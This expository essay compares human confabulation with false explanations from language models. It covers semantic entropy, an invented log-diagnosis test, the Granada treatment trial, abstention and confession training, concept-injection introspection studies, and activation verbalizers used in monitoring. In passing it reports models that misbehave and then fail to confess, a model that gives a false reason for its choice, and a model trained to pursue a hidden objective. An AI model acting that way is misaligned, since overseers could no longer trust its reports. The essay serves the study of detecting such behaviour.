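In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose testing people and models on parallel tasks. They start from an experiment in which people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" and then falsely remember "sleep". Their version would test long-term memory with ambiguous or misleading cues, so that people have to check what comes to mind. They plan to measure accuracy, reaction times and mental effort in people, and to give models similar tasks with tailored prompts. They expect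 models to confabulate more when prompts are vague.

The proposal has no results yet. The comparison will depend on how closely the tailored prompts match the human tasks, and reaction times have no clear equivalent in a model. Vague prompts also allow more acceptable answers, so the researchers will have to decide in advance which answers count as false. A model might also have in its context what people have to remember, as in Wu's experiments on choice blindness. If the researchers left that material out, the model would be relying on training they did not control.

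### Measuring the spread of answers

All these tests require someone to know or judge the truth. Semantic entropy, the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), doesn't. The researchers ask a model the same question several times, usually ten, and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "the card had expired" and "the card was out of date" count as one. They then calculate how widely the answers are spread:

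SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, in the simpler version of the method that needs no access to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model says six times that a payment failed because the card had expired, three times that the connection timed out, and once that a fraud filter blocked it. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers gave different causes, and 0 if they all gave the expired card as the cause. The method treats a high value as a warning. But if the user had mistyped the account number, the ten answers giving the expired card would all be wrong, and their entropy of 0 would make them look the most reliable.

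The software can also group answers incorrectly. For a question about when a television service had started, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so treated compatible answers as a sign of uncertainty. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, such as Llama 2, the method still scored wrong answers higher than right ones 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without grouping by meaning and 50% for chance.

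Comparing a model's repeated answers misses errors that it makes every time, because asking again changes only the random draw of tokens. The altered models in Ou's experiment wrote almost every poem on the wrong topic when they weren't warned, so their answers would have varied very little.

Models repeat the same error often enough to matter. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's answers to a question all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions and got a score of only 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

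Results have been weaker still with newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven question sets with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. Depending on the question set, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that drew a false answer.

The answers behind the 99% were probably not all alike. They were summaries of financial texts with easily confused names, and the researchers grouped them by overall similarity, so two summaries that differed in one crucial figure could have ended up in the same group. When the researchers replaced the groups with a graded measure of similarity, GPT-5.4's score on these summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75, so the summaries must have contained some useful variation.

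Pawar and colleagues also tried measures based on the probability of each token, which can reveal uncertainty even when all of a model's answers mean the same thing. With GPT-5.4, one of these measures scored between 0.56 and 0.81 and did better than standard semantic entropy on all seven question sets. It failed when the model was both consistent and confident. No method they tried was best in every case.

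A false explanation can make later ones harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in long answers from four small Qwen models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first, although there were almost four times as many later claims. Once the first claim was part of the context, it narrowed what could plausibly follow. HW's adoption story likewise built on his first answer. An engineer using semantic entropy should therefore test the first explanation separately from any that build on it.

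Papers also define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for errors that persist no matter how the model is run, which is nearly the opposite of the 2024 definition. A detector that works well for one definition could miss almost everything covered by the other.

A model that answers "I can't tell" ten times has the same entropy, zero, as one that names the same wrong cause ten times. If it abstains five times and guesses "network" five times, the entropy rises to 0.69, even though the five abstentions were right. Entropy helps find answers that depend on chance, but someone still has to read them to judge whether they are right.

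### A worked test

The following illustrative test combines these methods, and all its counts are invented. A model receives 400 short cases from a web service, 100 of each of four kinds, and answers the neutral question "Did anything go wrong, and if so, why?"

In the first kind of case, experimenters plant a fault, such as a full disk, and the log shows it. In the second, they plant a fault but remove the lines that reveal it, leaving a log that fits four causes equally well. In the third, the service ran normally. The fourth is a real outage whose records someone deleted before anybody investigated, so even the experimenters don't know the cause.

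| Kind of case | Names planted cause | Names another cause | "Cannot tell" | "Nothing went wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cause visible | 82 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Planted cause hidden | 16 | 48 | 34 | 2 |
| No anomaly | – | 12 | 5 | 83 |
| Cause nobody could know | – | 38 | 60 | 2 |

"Cannot tell" includes answers that list several possible causes without choosing one. The counts give four rates:

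- False explanation, the share of hidden-cause cases in which the model names a wrong cause: 48/100 = 48%
- Correct abstention, the share of cases without enough evidence in which it says it cannot tell: (34 + 60)/200 = 47%
- False alarm, the share of normal cases in which it reports a fault and names a cause: 12/100 = 12%
- Over-abstention, the share of cases with enough evidence in which it says it cannot tell: (10 + 5)/200 = 7.5%

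The model named 38 causes for the old outages. These count as failures to abstain but not as false explanations, since one or two could be true. In the hidden-cause cases, it named a cause 64 times and was right 16 times. Guessing among four equally likely causes would be expected to give about the same share, so the correct answers aren't evidence that it knew the cause. A much higher share would suggest that the experimenters had left a clue in the log.

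The next table compares these results with three strategies that require no reading at all.

| | False explanation | Correct abstention | False alarm | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model | 48% | 47% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Always names one of the four causes | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always says "cannot tell" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always says "nothing went wrong" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

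A model that always says "cannot tell" gets perfect results on three of the four rates, and so does one that always says "nothing went wrong", so each strategy can be detected only from the remaining rate. Experimenters should also report how often the model names a visible cause correctly, because a model could choose the right kind of answer every time and still misread the log.

A single score would hide these differences and depend on the mix of cases. Here the model gives the best available answer in 259 of 400 cases, or 65%, compared with 50% for the useless strategy of always saying "cannot tell". If three quarters of the cases had lacked enough evidence, split equally between the two kinds, the model would have scored 56% and that strategy 75%.

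Experimenters could also add the log of an old, repaired fault to half of the hidden-cause cases and see whether the model blamed that fault again. They could ask the model to cite the log line that supported each explanation. Two engineers with the complete logs could mark the answers without knowing which model had written them. Other engineers could try the hidden-cause cases with only the model's version of the log, to check that the remaining lines didn't reveal the cause.

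Running each case ten times would show which false explanations were stable. Suppose the model named the same wrong cause every time in 30 of the 48 cases. Semantic entropy would be zero in those 30, so it could flag at most the other 18. Comparing each explanation with the planted cause would show that all 48 were wrong.

With 100 cases of each kind, the 48% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and running the same cases again would not reduce it much. Detecting a small improvement between two versions of a model would take several hundred different faults. To test how a model explains its own output, experimenters could plant a different type of cause, such as the swapped words in Cetoli's experiment.

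### What a pass would not show

A model could pass these tests and still confabulate when nobody is questioning it. Belli and colleagues gave the full Confabulation Battery to A.G., the man who was certain that his sister was stealing from him. He answered all 165 questions correctly but continued to confabulate spontaneously. The Spanish trial excluded two of 24 patients who confabulated spontaneously because they did not confabulate in the interview. An agent might likewise answer every test question well and then, during a long task, invent a reason for a failed command and act on it, which only a record of its ordinary work would reveal.

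The timing of the test matters too. A.G. took the battery more than two and a half years after his first visit, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that he might have confabulated more if he had taken it earlier. A model's result applies only to the version, instructions and tools tested, and a developer can change any of these quickly.

Published questions are a particular problem because a model may have learned the expected answers from the papers that print them. The question about 13 March 1985, to which the expected answer is "I don't know", appears in many papers, usually with that answer beside it, and in the title of a case study. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui et al., 2026) describes a different kind of experiment, in which models had to fill in missing events in people's lives. It used unpublished texts and included open models whose training data had been checked for contamination.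 A test of hidden causes could use newly generated faults and keep them private.

New faults would only partly solve the problem, because a developer could still train a model on the test's format. The model might learn that a short log followed by a question about causes usually calls for "cannot tell". The visible-cause cases would catch a model that relied only on this pattern, but not one that responded to small signs of editing, such as a gap in the log's time stamps. Experimenters should therefore make similar cuts to the visible-cause logs, removing only irrelevant lines. They should also try the test in a different setting, such as faults in laboratory equipment. If the model abstained correctly on web servers but invented causes for a broken centrifuge, it would have learned to pass the original test without learning when to abstain in general.

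## Treatments for confabulation and their counterparts in models

Few researchers have tried to treat confabulation, and fewer still have compared treated patients with untreated ones. The best attempt so far is a small hospital trial in Granada, Spain, which Mónica Triviño and her colleagues describe in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*.

### Nine sessions in Granada

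The 20 patients in the trial had confabulated for at least three months after a brain injury without improving. All acted on their confabulations, for example by trying to leave the hospital to go to work. Ten patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks. The other ten spent those weeks on a waiting list before the hospital offered them the same sessions.

In each session the patient had to learn 12 items. Depending on the session, these were everyday words and pictures, famous people and news stories, or facts and photographs from the patient's own life and the therapist's. The patient then recalled as many as possible, immediately and again after ten minutes, with hints for any they missed. For each item, the patient also had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined it, and whether it came from the therapist.

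After each round of recall, the therapist went through the correct answers, the errors and the gaps with the patient. She pointed out every error and showed the original item again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt her. She also told the patient to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

Before and after treatment, the patients did three sessions with new material and no feedback. The table gives their mean scores. The last column covers the five patients who stayed in hospital long enough to be treated after waiting.

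| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, after three weeks | Waiting list, after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 | 11.0 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 39.2 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 | 22.6 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 | 12.4 |

The treated patients did not leave more questions unanswered after treatment, so the advice not to guess was probably not the main reason they improved. Their correct answers and confabulations together came to 52 before treatment and about 51 after it, but the share that was correct doubled from 42% to 84%. The patients on the waiting list left fewer questions unanswered after three weeks and confabulated more. Triviño and colleagues suggest that letting patients confabulate unchecked leads to more confabulation.

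The benefit seems to have extended to daily life. All 15 patients who completed the treatment had been acting on their confabulations, most of them every day. According to relatives and therapists, 13 stopped after treatment and the other two acted on them no more than once a week. On standard memory tests, the patients' learning and recall stayed poor, but they added fewer than half as many false words as before when recalling a list freely. The treatment apparently changed how patients used their remaining memory without repairing the memory damage.

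The trial has serious weaknesses. Instead of randomising patients, the researchers assigned them to the two groups in turn, and later by home town so that people on the waiting list would live close enough to come back for treatment. Five of the ten waiting patients still left before receiving it. The researchers registered the trial only after they had the results, and had analysed the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest. The therapist knew who was in which group. Waiting patients received no comparable attention, which might account for part of the difference between the groups.

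Triviño and colleagues report that the effect lasted beyond 18 months, but they followed up only five patients, and only one of them at 18 months. They also excluded people with dementia or a history of alcohol abuse, which rules out most patients with Korsakoff syndrome. Every treated patient received the whole package, so the trial can't show which part worked.

### Single cases and a replication

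Two earlier case studies inspired the Granada treatment. *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services* (Brooks, 2022) reviewed both, along with 11 other studies.

In 2000 Dayus and van den Broek described a 42-year-old man whose delusional confabulations had barely changed in the six years since an aneurysm ruptured in his brain. He also swore constantly. During interviews on familiar topics, he pressed a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and a therapist kept a separate count. He earned praise when his count came within 25% of the therapist's, and later within 10%. His delusional outbursts fell from 5.65 a day to 0.15, although he had used the clicker only for swearing. But a person can hold back outbursts, so he may have learned to keep his false beliefs to himself.

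In 2002 Del Grosso Desteri and colleagues described a 53-year-old woman with brain damage from a herpes infection. She recorded her confabulations in a diary, and her therapists confronted her with the differences between the entries and what had really happened. She confabulated less afterwards, but she had also received conventional rehabilitation, including practice with a calendar and a timer.

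Another patient in Brooks's review, a 51-year-old man treated by Burgess and McNeil, used a diary to check his memories. After five weeks he could test his confabulations against the evidence, had stopped acting on them, and no longer quarrelled with his wife. He may still have had the false memories, but they did less harm.

Another approach is to prevent errors instead of correcting them. In a 2019 study, Rensen and colleagues used this method to teach everyday tasks to people with Korsakoff syndrome. Staff supplied the right information without confronting patients. Provoked confabulations became less frequent, but the frequency of spontaneous ones did not change. StatPearls warns that contradicting patients may prolong confabulation because they try to explain the contradiction, as HW did when he said his children were adopted. Triviño and colleagues think that confrontation fails when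 relatives do it haphazardly and without proof. Their therapist corrected every error and could show patients the original item as proof.

Nearly all of the evidence on treatments for confabulation comes from individual patients. *Interventions for confabulation* (Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, 2022) found 11 studies of ten types of treatment. Most of the treatments reduced or ended confabulation, but most of the studies were of poor quality. Failed treatments of a single patient are also less likely to be published than successful ones, so the true success rate is probably lower than it looks.

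Triviño has since run a larger replication, which finished in January 2018 with 57 participants. The registry entry, as copied in trials.co's *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation*, lists brain-injured patients who did not confabulate and healthy people as comparison groups. All the confabulating patients were treated, so the replication can't separate the effect of treatment from natural recovery, which the first trial tried to do. The entry lists no results.

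### Truer, rarer or more modest

The Granada patients gave more accurate answers, but the man with the clicker may only have spoken up less often. Developers who want to reduce a model's false explanations need to know whether its explanations have become more accurate or only less frequent.

The invented test in the previous section included 100 cases in which experimenters had planted a fault and removed the log lines that revealed it. The remaining log fitted four causes equally well. The table shows how three changes might affect the model's answers in those cases, again with invented counts.

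| Change | Names the right cause | Names a wrong cause | Names no cause | Share right when it names one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 48 | 36 | 25% |
| Adds "probably" to every explanation | 16 | 48 | 36 | 25% |
| Learns to abstain more often | 6 | 18 | 76 | 25% |
| Receives the missing lines | 82 | 6 | 12 | 93% |

Adding "probably" makes the explanations less confident, but they are still too confident, since three out of four are wrong. Abstaining more often removes 30 false explanations, which is useful, but an engineer who gets an explanation has no more reason to trust it than before. Only supplying the missing lines makes the explanations more likely to be true, because it adds information about what happened.

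Training on thousands of past faults could teach a model which causes are common and so improve its guesses, but it couldn't give the model information about which fault had occurred this time. This may be different when a model explains its own behaviour, because its activations might contain the information it needs.

### Feedback against a known answer

Training is a closer counterpart of the therapist's feedback than a user correcting each reply, because the effects of feedback within a conversation seldom outlast it. Such feedback has also had mixed effects, as in the word-pair experiments by Ranjan and colleagues. But trainers, like the therapist, must know the right answer.

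Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Self-Interpretability* by setting the causes of a model's choices themselves. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to random preferences. One model might learn, for example, to give quiet surroundings twice the weight of natural light. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature and compared the replies with the preferences they had trained in.

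The models' reports were fairly accurate from the start. Further training on correct reports made them more accurate, even about decisions the researchers had not trained the models to make. The preferences were random, so a model couldn't have worked them out from common sense about what people look for in a flat. Nisbett and Wilson thought people use that kind of common sense to explain their own choices. A model might have imagined a few choices and noted which option it would pick, but a report reached that way would still be true.

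In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of explanations that they could check with other methods. One task was to say which parts of a prompt had affected the answer, which researchers can check by removing those parts and seeing whether the answer changes. The trained models could explain cases they had not seen. A model usually learned to explain its own computations better than a different model learned to explain them, even when the other model was more capable.

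That comparison is strong evidence that a model can draw on information about itself that an outsider lacks. It is a form of the test needed in the addition example, where Claude described carrying the one as any schoolchild would. But both studies trained models to report lasting or repeatable features of how they work. A user who asks about one strange word in a reply wants to know what caused a single event, and that cause may have left nothing behind in the model.

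### Permission not to answer

Clinicians can simply tell a patient that silence is better than a guess. The equivalent for a model is to change the scoring that rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues' training scheme, TruthRL, subtracts a point for a false answer, so a model faced with four equally likely causes should abstain. They reported that the scheme cut false answers by 28.9% compared with ordinary training.

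Abstaining can also make the remaining answers more reliable, provided the model can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. Of the two OpenAI models compared earlier, the older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions it answered and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 46%, though the newer model got slightly fewer right overall. The newer model seems to have skipped many questions that the older one got wrong, without knowing more of the answers.

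This selection can't help when the evidence fits every cause equally well, because the model then can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones. In the invented test, 25% of the answers it gives are therefore right, however often it abstains.

The Granada patients improved instead by giving more correct answers, without leaving more questions blank. Being made to look carefully at each item may have helped them more than permission not to answer. Developers who copy only the permission should expect fewer false explanations but not more true ones. They should also watch for models that abstain when the answer is available to them.

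### Naming sources and owning up

Practice in naming sources might have helped the Granada patients, whose source errors halved. But some of that improvement probably came from the drop in confabulations, since an invented item seldom has a correct source.

Developers could reward a model for quoting a log line as evidence for its explanation and correctly stating where the line came from. A program can check both the quote and its source, so the training would need little human labor. It would discourage the model from inventing evidence or presenting its own earlier guess as something the user had said. The model could still quote a real line unrelated to the fault, so somebody would have to check that the evidence supported the conclusion.

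*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer, in which it reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, the confession was rewarded only for honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated.

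Similarly, the therapist praised the man with the clicker for counting his swear words accurately, however many there were. His swearing also fell, from an average of 324 to 70, whereas OpenAI's method is meant to expose misconduct without reducing it. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest.

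Confession training suits cases in which the model could read the real reason but gave another, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it explained leaving out Einstein. It could also help with bluffing, if the model has some indication that it is guessing. When a model can neither see the cause nor tell that it is guessing, it has nothing to confess. The training also requires someone or something to judge whether a confession is honest. A judge who can read the transcript can check whether the model ran a test, but can't check its explanation for a failure that the transcript doesn't record.

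### Records in place of memory

A diary supplies facts that a patient's memory has lost. Models also benefit from records, which in two experiments were the models' own earlier text. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice far more often when its earlier reasons were missing from the context, and Gemma gave in to an adviser more often when it couldn't see its first answer.

That kind of record can contain confabulations. Del Grosso Desteri's patient wrote hers in her diary, which became useful only when therapists compared it with the facts. Many coding agents write notes for themselves to read in later sessions. If an agent guesses that a full disk caused a failure and records the guess as fact, it may later treat the note as evidence. A log written by the surrounding software is safer because it doesn't depend on what the model believed.

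Software could record several of the hidden causes that models now have to guess at. A filter could leave a notice in the context when it replaces a reply, and a product could mark the point where it switched to another model. In Cetoli's experiment, a one-line note that software had replaced "the" with "scarf" would have given the models the true explanation. Users might not want to see such notices, and a developer may prefer to keep some filters secret.

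Patients and models may not properly use the records they have. Triviño and colleagues avoided diaries because many patients have trouble writing, or see no point in keeping a diary when they don't believe their memory is impaired. Burgess and McNeil's patient needed prompts to consult his diary, some of them from his family. Developers can similarly tell a model to read the log before it gives a diagnosis, or have software put the relevant lines into its context.

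A long log is also hard to interpret, so a model can miss a cause that was recorded. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu and colleagues gave models 335 failures from real business software, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and other measurements. The best model, Claude 3.5 with specially designed tools, found the full cause in 11.34% of cases. That score is long out of date, and current models are far more capable.

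### Telling a model that it can introspect

The quick recovery in Granada suggested to Triviño and colleagues that the patients could still check their memories but weren't doing so. Some models may similarly be able to check their reports about themselves but not do so.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected one of nine concepts, such as "death" or "programming", into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the start of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model whether it detected anything. The opening text was fixed, so the model couldn't infer the injection from odd words of its own, as models sometimes could in Lindsey's experiments.

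With a plain description of the procedure, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that argued that models can introspect, explained how information from earlier text remains available inside a transformer, and summarized Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

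The document therefore made the model's reports more accurate, although the model still usually denied real injections. After an injection, the activations at around layer 60 of 64 already pointed strongly towards "yes", but the last few layers weakened this signal before the model answered. Macar and colleagues found a similar default towards "no" in Gemma.

The other conditions don't support the conclusion that models need accurate information about themselves. The table averages two rates, correct reports of an injection and correct denials, so a model that always said "no" would score 50%.

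| Model | Procedure described in the prompt | Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Injection (true) | None | 50.1% |
| Qwen 32B | Injection (true) | Document on introspection | 69.6% |
| Qwen 32B | Retraining (false) | Document on introspection | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | Unspecified | Meaningless filler | 84% |
| Qwen 72B | Injection (true) | None | 55% |
| Qwen 72B | Injection (true) | Document on introspection | 88.6% |
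| Llama 70B | Injection (true) | None | 75.2% |
| Llama 70B | Injection (true) | Document on introspection | 37.9% |

The same document that helped both Qwen models pushed Llama below chance. In the smaller Qwen, meaningless filler worked better than the document when the question vaguely asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The model could have answered that question just because the concept was active, without detecting any interference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning tampering may trigger a trained habit of denial, which a vague question avoids, but they haven't tested this.

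The row on retraining shows the limits of such reports most clearly. The researchers told the model that they might have retrained its weights to favour a concept, when they had actually injected one. The model reported retraining more accurately than it had reported injection. It had detected something real but attributed it to a false cause, because the prompt offered no other. Anyone who asks a model a leading question about a hidden cause can expect the same error.

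Generic disturbance doesn't fully explain the results. Injections hardly changed the model's answers to simple factual questions, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. But answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. The researchers could also recover some information about which concept they had injected, and the document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a maximum of 3.17. They don't claim that the model monitors its own thinking.

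### Reading activations with a second model

If a model's own reports are unreliable, another option is to read its activations directly. In 2026, Anthropic researchers built a tool for this called a natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe how the tool works and why they distrust its explanations.

The tool uses two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short pieces of English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the recreated activation is close to the original. The researchers measure success over many activations as the fraction of variance explained:

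FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ its reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E the average over all cases. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average activation scores 0. The tools for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer has helped researchers explain some real anomalies. In one test, a Claude model ignored the result from a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model was relying on a stored answer, and a separate method of tracing the computation confirmed this. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the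 replies. A user who asked the model about the switch would probably have received a plausible guess.

Šekrst and Geld object that the reward doesn't require a description to be a true explanation. Suppose the verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry", so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Because both claims are written in fluent English, readers can easily overlook that they have very different support.

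The Anthropic researchers' tests partly support this. When they deleted single claims from the descriptions, true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, but the trend was noisy. Those claims were all about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. Šekrst and Geld, however, rely mostly on imagined examples, which show that a false explanation could score well but don't measure how often one does.

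They compare the problem with Nisbett and Wilson's findings and with choice blindness. Gazzaniga's interpreter is an equally good comparison, since the verbalizer also produces a fluent account of a process it did not take part in. But P.S.'s left hemisphere received no information about the snow, whereas the verbalizer receives the activation itself, recovers part of its content and fills in the rest.

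Researchers can catch a verbalizer's confabulations if they know independently what happened in the model. They can edit its description of an activation, turn the edited version back into an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme, the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. They can also train a model to behave a certain way for a known reason, then check whether the verbalizer helps reveal it. In one test, an automated investigator used the verbalizer to find a hidden objective that a model had been trained to pursue, without seeing the training data.

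The Anthropic researchers advise looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and checking them by another method before relying on them. Šekrst and Geld reply that such a check is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as a secret goal in a model already in public use. Researchers can measure the verbalizer's error rate by planting causes, but that rate may not hold for goals that nobody planted. In a December 2026 update on his team's priorities at Anthropic, Lindsey wrote that tools for turning activations into text already support monitors the company uses in production, but aren't yet reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard.
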